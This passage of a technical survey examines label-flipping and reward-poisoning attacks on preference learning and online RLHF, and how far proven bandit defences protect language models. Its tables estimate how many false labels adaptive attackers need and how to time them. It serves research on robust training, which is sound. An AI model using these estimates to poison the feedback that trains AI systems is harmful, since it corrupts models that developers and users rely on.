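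With more arms, the schedule is hard to predict because it depends on uncorrupted results between rival arms and on RUCB's random choices. A preset list of corruptions therefore becomes wasteful again, but a rule does not. Lyu and colleagues' attack follows such a rule, forging the same win rate whenever the target comes up, regardless of the learner's current estimates.

### Luring a learner to the right place

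*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) compares fixed attack rules with attacks that react to the learner's progress. The learner uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of how valuable each action seems in each state. Both attackers see the current state and action, but only the adaptive one sees the table.

The main example is a chain of five states with a goal at the right-hand end. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and loses 0.1 for every move. The attacker wants the agent to walk into the wall whenever it is in the leftmost state, but an agent that has learned to move right rarely goes there. The adaptive attacker first rewards moves that lead to the leftmost state, then teaches the agent to walk into the wall once it arrives. If there are several target states, the attacker starts with the most distant one.

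Zhang and colleagues count the steps in which the agent's table disagrees with the target policy. Under a hand-designed rule, there were 9,430 such steps out of 100,000, about 310 times as many as the 30.4 under a hand-designed adaptive attack. However, the adaptive attack could change each reward by up to 1, while the rule could change it by only 0.2. When the limit was 0.1 for both, the best adaptive attacks the researchers found did no better than the best rules.

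The gap widens as the number of states grows. For grid worlds, Zhang and colleagues prove that the adaptive attack takes a number of steps polynomial in the number of states. For the rule, they prove only an exponential upper bound. In chains of 3 to 12 states, the number of steps grew roughly exponentially for the best rule they found and linearly for the adaptive attacks. This is good evidence that rules can be slow, but it doesn't prove that every rule must be.

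The polynomial result also has several conditions:

- The attacker knows the environment and the learning algorithm, and sees the learner's table.
- The learner explores by occasionally acting at random.
- The number of target states grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of states.
- The attacker can change each reward by as much as the attack requires.

The cost here is time spent off target, so the ratio of 310 says nothing directly about how much feedback each attacker altered.

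A similar problem arises with responses a language model almost never produces. An attacker could reward responses a little closer to the target, wait for the model to shift, and then reward even closer ones. But an annotator who always prefers the response closer to the target would do much the same without watching the model. None of these papers tests how well that rule would work.

### Knowing the data in advance

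Some attacks that look adaptive depend on foreknowledge. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) studies an attacker who knows a stream of 400 examples, in order, before training starts and alters a limited number of them. The learner is a simple classifier that updates after every example. This attacker did more damage than one who ignored the order. If only the final classifier mattered, the best examples to alter were usually near the end of the stream, but they were at the start if the learning rate fell quickly.

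The gain comes from timing, which the attacker can plan entirely beforehand. *Attacks on Online Learners* (2023) notes that access to the full future data stream turns the online problem into an offline one.

An attacker can also do well without knowing the future. *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) studies an attacker who estimates future data from the data seen so far, plans several steps ahead, carries out one step and plans again. The researchers compare this attacker with one who knows the true distribution of the data. When there are finitely many possible examples, their bound on the difference in cost shrinks as 1/√n after n observations, so 100 times as much data makes the bound ten times smaller.

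Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, compare an attacker who sees a fixed dataset before corrupting it with one who doesn't. They prove that a learner can cancel the benefit of seeing the sample by collecting a much larger one and training on a random part of it. The theorem covers label flips. For a learner that uses n examples, a sample size that grows as n⁴ is enough, which is about a trillion when n is 1,000, before constants. They also prove that some tasks need polynomially more data when the attacker can see the sample.

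Offline attackers on preference data already use this kind of knowledge. The attack in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* searches all the comparisons for the smallest set of flips. Liu and Shroff describe a bandit attacker who waits until a batch is complete, then calculates the smallest change to its rewards before the learner updates. Someone with access to the stored labels can still do this when rounds are large, but an ordinary annotator doesn't have that access.

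### A guarantee against attackers who react

*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) calculates the most damage a reactive attacker could do. At each step, the learner receives a poisoned example with probability ε and a clean one otherwise. The attacker sees the whole history and chooses the content of the poisoned examples, but not when they arrive.

Let ℓ(θ) be the damage when the model's parameters are θ, and let θ′ be the parameters after the next update. Bose and colleagues look for a function λ and a number c such that

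ℓ(θ) + E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ) ≤ c

for all parameters and all poisoned examples that the attacker may use. Adding this up over a long run cancels the λ terms, apart from the first and last, so the average damage can't exceed c. If λ is quadratic, finding a good bound is a convex problem for two simple learners, one that estimates an average and one that fits a linear classifier. A developer can then choose the learning rate and regularisation to balance ordinary accuracy against a low c.

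The researchers tested classifiers on image data with ε from 1% to 5%, using two gradient-based attacks and a label-flipping attack. The damage always stayed below the bound. They also trained linear reward models to predict helpfulness or correctness on HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rate single responses from 0 to 4. The models used 30 features derived from the language model BERT. They were vulnerable when the training settings were poorly chosen, and using the bound to choose settings lowered the possible damage.

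A bound on reactive attackers also covers fixed ones, since a reactive attacker can ignore what it observes. But Bose and colleagues don't measure how much more damage a reactive attacker does than a fixed one. They cite Wang and Chaudhuri as evidence that dynamic attacks are stronger, although that experiment measures the effect of foreknowledge. Extending the method to deep networks trained on human feedback remains future work.

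### What an attacker could react to in preference training

Annotators see the model's current responses before they label each pair, however rarely the model changes. If 1% of pairs concern the target, an attacker who flips labels at positions chosen in advance wastes about 99 flips out of 100. An attacker who looks at each pair first can avoid this waste even when rounds are large, but so can one who follows a fixed rule based on what the pair contains.

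An attacker who controls only a small share of the labels sees fewer relevant pairs, unless the attacker is a user who can write the prompts. A policy that keeps sampling widely produces more relevant pairs, which gives the attacker more labels to falsify. Waiting for rare actions helps the attacker less here than in bandits, because the standard losses for DPO and reward models don't divide by the probability of a response.

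**Whether earlier poison worked.** An attacker who doesn't know how many false labels are enough has to overspend or risk failure. Suppose the number lies somewhere between 100 and 10,000, false labels keep their effect from round to round, and the attacker can test the model after each update. The attacker can then start small and add more only if the attack hasn't worked yet:

| Rounds | Total false labels after each round | Most that the attacker overspends |
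|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 100 times |
| 2 | 1,000, then 10,000 | 10 times |
| 3 | 464, 2,154, then 10,000 | 4.6 times |
| 7 | 193, 373, 720 and so on, up to 10,000 | 1.9 times |

By this calculation, an adaptive attacker keeps much of the advantage with two or three large rounds. An attacker could get some of the same information by rehearsing on a copy of the model before training starts, as Pathmanathan and colleagues did to find influential pairs.

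However, small effects are hard to detect. If the target normally appears in 1% of responses, an attacker needs about 400 responses to notice a rise to 2% at two standard errors. A chatbot user with the right prompts can easily collect that many, but the average MultiPref annotator labelled only 184 pairs, across all subjects. With wide sampling, fresh honest labels can weaken the poison between rounds. Testing the model then shows the attacker how much more poison to add, but the attacker still has to add it.

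**When to stop.** In the earlier batch example, the target honestly wins 40% of comparisons and needs a majority in the first round. An attacker who sees the honest results can flip exactly as many as necessary. One who fixes the rounds in advance has to allow for bad luck. These are the average numbers of flips, with a 95% chance of success for the fixed list:

| Comparisons in the round | Sees the results first | Fixed list | Advantage |
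|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 | 17 | 1.6 |
| 250,000 | 25,001 | About 25,370 | 1.01 |

An adaptive attacker's advantage almost disappears in large rounds, because chance matters less. It can disappear entirely when the attacker controls only a small share of the labels. An attacker with too few labels to reach the majority threshold never gets to a point where stopping is safe, and does best by voting for the target every time.

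Wide sampling has a similar effect. In the earlier example with a fixed reference model and β = 0.1, the attacker could never stop flipping labels, so adapting would save almost no flips. If developers reset the reference model and the trained model settles on the target, even a non-adaptive rule no longer needs to flip labels.

### The experiment that would measure the advantage

A direct test would train the same language model several times with the same prompts, total number of labels and target. This is feasible, since Asghari and colleagues used a simulated rater and fewer than 20,000 comparisons. The runs could divide those comparisons into 1, 3, 30 and 300 rounds, ranging from one-off training to updates after every 67 comparisons.

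Each schedule would need three attackers: one with a fixed list, one with a fixed rule, and one who can test the model after every update and change tactics. All three should have the same knowledge of the prompts and the same chance to rehearse on a copy of the model. Otherwise, the researchers couldn't tell whether an attacker did better by reacting to updates or by knowing more in advance. For each attacker, they would look for the smallest number of false labels that makes the model give the target response to, say, half of new prompts.

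With a single round, an attacker following a fixed rule and one reacting to the model should need the same number of poisoned comparisons, which checks the method. If the two numbers were still close at 300 rounds, watching the model would give an attacker little advantage, and experiments with fixed rules would be a fair guide to online attacks. Repeating the runs with a small share of attackers, and with the reference model fixed or reset, would test the calculations above.

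As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to test whether adaptive attackers keep their cost advantage in online RLHF or iterative DPO. Even Yang, Lyu and colleagues' attack on online RLHF follows a fixed rule, because its forged win rates never change.

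## Do the defences proved for bandits protect language models?

Theorists have designed bandit learners that keep working when an attacker alters part of the feedback, and have proved upper bounds on the regret each altered label can cause. These bounds can guarantee strong protection for a learner with ten features, but they are too loose to be useful for one with as many features as a language model's reward model.

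### What the standard guarantee limits

A typical guarantee adds a penalty for corruption to the learner's ordinary regret. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm with regret of order d√T + dC, where d is the number of features, T is the number of rounds and C is the total corruption. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu) proves a bound of the same form for comparisons, with C as the number of flipped labels.

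With ten features and a million rounds, the regret bound is 10,000 units without an attack, leaving out constants and logarithms, and 1,000 flips add another 10,000. If the attacker's target is half a unit worse than the best response, each round in which the learner picks it twice adds one unit of regret, so there can be at most 20,000 such rounds. The attacker would need about 49,000 flips to make this happen in half of all rounds. In the earlier example with RUCB and ten arms, about 1,330 flips were enough without a defence.

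However, regret is a poor measure of a narrow attack. If a backdoor trigger appears in 5,000 of the million prompts and each bad response adds one unit of regret, an attack that succeeds every time adds only 5,000 units. The bound is twice that even when C is zero.

### Giving uncertain comparisons less weight

Di, He and Gu call their algorithm robust contextual dueling bandits (RCDB). It fits a linear reward to all past comparisons, but gives each one the weight

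w = min(1, a/u), where u = √(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ).

Here φ is the difference between the two responses' features, and Σ summarises these differences for the pairs the learner has already compared. The uncertainty u is high when earlier comparisons provide little information about this one.

A flipped label can distort the estimate by an amount proportional to w·u, which never exceeds a. All C flips together therefore distort it by at most a·C. The algorithm sets a in proportion to √d/C, so this total is no larger than the ordinary statistical error. The dC term in the regret comes from the rounds where labels have reduced weight.

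The learner also gives honest labels less weight. With ten features, a budget of 100 flips and reward differences of at most 2, the first comparison along an unexplored direction counts as about a tenth of a label. The learner needs roughly 1,800 comparisons along that direction before it gives the next comparison full weight.

In the earlier example of a rare topic, seven false votes gave the target a majority of 19 out of 37. Weighting would not change that majority, but the 37 votes together would count as only about four. The learner would therefore change very little in response to them, and just as little if all 37 were honest.

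### Why each flip can cost d units

*Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* shows that no algorithm can avoid the dC term. Suppose one of ten arms always pays 1 and the others pay nothing. An attacker with a budget of 100 can change the good arm's reward to zero the first 100 times the learner pulls it.

Until then, all the arms look the same. After 500 rounds, the learner has pulled at least five of them fewer than 100 times. If the good arm is one of those, the learner has lost more than 400 units. With d arms, the loss is of the order dC, even if the learner knows the budget.

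Wang, Zuo and colleagues prove the same kind of limit for any algorithm on K ordinary arms, and Di, He and Gu prove one for comparisons. These results assume a strong adversary, who acts after seeing the learner's choice. Di and Gu show that a learner can reach the same d√T + dC rate even when an adversary also changes the true rewards every round. Shifting preferences therefore needn't make the penalty worse, although Di and Gu's method for general sets of actions takes too much computation to be practical.

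### The learner has to guess the budget

RCDB must be given C, or a tolerance that C won't exceed. The regret is of order d√T plus d times the tolerance if the attacker stays within it, but the theorem gives no guarantee if the attacker exceeds it. A tolerance of √T, which is 1,000 flips in a million rounds, keeps the regret at order d√T. A higher tolerance weakens the guarantee even when nobody attacks.

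*Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* also proves that for any algorithm whose regret on clean data is at most R, there is a problem in which 2R of corruption makes its regret linear. For a learner with a regret of 1,000 units over a million rounds, 2,000 units of corruption are enough. The attacker makes the best arm look like one that the learner would soon abandon, much as in the oracle attack.

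A defence can therefore raise the amount of corruption an attack needs from the order of log T to √T or more, but it can't protect a no-regret learner from every attack that uses a sublinear amount. The algorithm in *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (Tani and Futami, 2026) keeps regret sublinear without needing C as an input, but some sublinear amount of corruption must still defeat it.

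### The bound with 4,096 features

The smaller Llama 2 model in Kusaka and colleagues' experiments has d = 4,096 features. If an attacker flips 1% of a million labels, C is 10,000 and the bound's dC term is about 41 million. A learner that lost one unit in every round would lose only a million, so the bound gives no useful guarantee. Even without any flips, the d√T term is 4.1 million, which is still more than a million.

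More labels don't help if the attacker controls a fixed share of them, because dC then grows as fast as T. The share has to be below 1/d:

| Features | Rounds before d√T falls below T | Largest share of flips before dC exceeds T |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 4,096 | 16.8 million | 0.024% |

These figures leave out a factor of 1/κ, where κ is the smallest slope of the Bradley-Terry curve. If rewards can differ by up to 6, κ is about 1/405, so the bound is about 405 times larger. Di, He and Gu remove this factor from the √T term with a second algorithm. The factor remains in the corruption term because the attacker can wait for comparisons where the slope is small.

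None of this proves that an attack on such a model would succeed. The lower bound for comparisons applies only when T is at least dC and at least 4d²/25. With 4,096 features, the second condition requires 2.7 million rounds. Real rewards may also vary along far fewer directions. If only 50 directions mattered, the limit on flips would be 2%.

RCDB's weighting might be useful even where its theorem gives no useful guarantee. By the algorithm's formula, choosing a pair from 16 sampled responses would take about 4 billion operations, fewer than Llama 2 7B needs to generate one token. But RCDB assumes that the features are known and that the reward is linear in them, and Di, He and Gu leave neural networks to future work.

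Collecting labels in batches weakens the guarantee further. *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (Oh, 2026) studies labels that are both corrupted and late. Its regret bound is of order d(√T + C + D), where d is the number of features, T is the number of rounds, C measures the corruption, and D is the square root of the total delay if an adversary controls the timing. A learner that collects 64 labels before each update waits an average of about 32 rounds for each label. Over a million rounds, D is then about 5,700, compared with 1,000 for √T. With batches of 20,000, D is 100,000, and the bound reaches T with ten features.

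### Wider confidence bounds for RUCB

AA-RUCB, the defence that Lyu and colleagues designed against their own attack, adds a third term to RUCB's optimistic win rate:

α·A·√(ln t) / (n·K²),

where n is the number of times the learner has compared the two arms and A is the largest number of flips the attacker can make. The extra optimism makes the learner slower to drop an arm that seems to be losing. Lyu and colleagues prove a regret of O(K² ln T + A√(ln T)), which looks like a small price for each flip.

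The formula doesn't cover the attacker's flips during a very long initial period. A flips can shift a win rate by A/n, and the third term covers that shift only once α·√(ln t) reaches K². In the paper's tests, K is 10 and α is 0.6, so this takes about e^27,778 rounds, a number with more than 12,000 digits. By then √(ln T) is at least 167, so the penalty is no longer small.

In those tests, AA-RUCB did better than the theorem guarantees. Regret grew sublinearly in runs of up to a million rounds when the attacker's budget was 10√T flips. For 500,000 rounds, this budget is 7,071 flips, of which the third term covers only about 154 per pair. Regret also stayed well below the linear worst case with budgets up to about 35,000 flips, or 7% of the rounds. Setting α to 28 would give full coverage by round 500,000 but make the learner explore much more.

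### A limit on flips for each trajectory

R-P2R, the defence in Yang, Lyu and colleagues' paper on online RLHF, assumes that the attacker can change at most C of the m answers about any one trajectory. When people have compared a trajectory with the baseline, R-P2R raises its share of wins, ō, to

ō + γ(1 − ō), where γ = C/(C + m).

This compensates for wins that the attacker may have erased. It can't undo a false win for a bad trajectory, so protection against those depends on making m large enough that C flips hardly matter. The theorem requires

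m = max{ 256·d_R·ln(4d_R/δ)/(ε₀²α²), 32·C·√d_R/(α·ε₀) },

where ε₀ is half the reward error that the reinforcement-learning algorithm tolerates.

The grid-world test uses d_R = 605, δ = 0.01, ε₀ = 0.0025 and α = 0.196. With these values, the first expression is 1,920,000 / (2.4 × 10⁻⁷), or about 8 × 10¹² comparisons for each action at each square, which is roughly a thousand for every person alive. The attacker may flip about 5 million of them, or one in 1.6 million. A larger m wouldn't raise this share, because the second expression grows in proportion to C.

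Under this attack, the learner with R-P2R chose the best action in 97.72% of 25 million trajectories, the same percentage as ordinary P2R without an attack. This is weak evidence that the correction works, because one flip in 1.6 million changes a win rate by less than 0.0001 percentage points. Ordinary P2R would probably have done just as well, but the paper doesn't report how it performed under the same attack.

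### Removing the riskiest pairs before DPO

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* presents a defence for a fixed preference dataset, which is meant to keep the trained policy close to the one DPO would have learned from clean labels. Yang, Xu and Lai score each pair by the size of the constant gradient shift that flipping its label causes in log-linear DPO. That size is the same whichever response the label favours, so the defender can rank the pairs without knowing which labels are false.

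Trim-K removes the K highest-scoring pairs, where K is now the largest number of flips expected, and trains on the rest. Soft-Trim-K keeps every pair but gives the top K less weight, with the highest-scoring pairs getting the least.

For a dataset of N pairs, let δ(K) be the highest score that remains after trimming. The remaining flips can shift the gradient by at most K·δ(K)/(N − K). Trimming also discards honest information, which shifts the gradient by at most

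(K·δ(K) + the sum of the K highest scores)/N.

If training stays within a bounded region, the final parameters can move by at most the total shift divided by the curvature of the loss.

This worst-case limit on the gradient is never lower than the limit for ordinary DPO, which is the sum of the K highest scores divided by N. If all scores equal s and the attacker flips 10% of the labels, the limits are 0.31s with trimming and 0.1s without. Trimming can still help, because the actual loss of honest information may be much smaller than its worst-case limit.

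Yang, Xu and Lai's main experiments use 160,000 training pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, with 384 fixed features from a small text-embedding model. The attacker flips 30% of the labels. The table shows the KL divergence between the policy trained on clean data and each attacked policy, where zero would mean full recovery:

| Labels the attacker flips | No trimming | Trim-K | Soft-Trim-K |
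|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with the highest impact | 0.155 | 0.018 | 0.064 |
| Pairs chosen to produce a target policy | 0.130 | 0.118 | 0.123 |

All three methods in the second row also include a penalty for moving away from the reference parameters. The first attack is the ideal case for Trim-K, which removes the pairs that the attacker flipped. Against the targeted attack, trimming reduces the divergence by only 9%.

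In further tests that included the HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback datasets, the versions with the penalty beat ordinary DPO when the attacker flipped 20% to 30% of the labels. At lower rates, the defence could distort the policy more than the attack did, and many of the language-model attacks described earlier needed rates of 5% or less.

### Random noise is an easier problem

Most earlier work on robust DPO, such as rDPO (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024), assumes that labels are wrong at random. If every label flips with the same probability ε, a win rate of p in the honest labels appears as p(1 − 2ε) + ε, and the learner can reverse this formula. With ε at 10%, a win rate of 40% appears as 42%, and the correction restores the original 40%.

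An attacker who chooses which comparisons to flip can turn a minority into a majority, which random flips with ε below one half can never do. Suppose the target wins 400 of 1,000 comparisons on one topic, and an attacker flips 200 of its losses, raising its win rate to 60%. Correcting for 10% random noise would raise this false win rate further, to 62.5%, because the correction assumes that noise has pulled the rate towards one half.

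### What the tests cover

| Defence | Limit the defender must know | Assumption about features | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCDB | Total flips | Reward linear in known features | Synthetic bandit |
| AA-RUCB | Total flips | None, arms are separate | Synthetic bandit with ten arms |
| R-P2R | Flips per trajectory | Candidate rewards include the true one | Grid world |
| Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K | Total flips | Log-linear policy with fixed features | Three preference datasets, each used once |

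The tests of the first three defences ran for many rounds but used simple learners. The tests of Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K used real preference data but no new rounds of labels, and the only tests beyond log-linear policies were preliminary ones with small nonlinear policies. None of these tests trained a full language model. Bose and colleagues' bounds on the damage reactive attackers can do also cover only simple learners.

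Developers could set a budget by capping the number of labels per account. If each account may supply at most 184 labels, the MultiPref average, five dishonest accounts can falsify at most 920, or 2.2% of MultiPref's roughly 42,000 labels. With 920 false labels, the dC term stays below T only if the reward model has 45 features or fewer.
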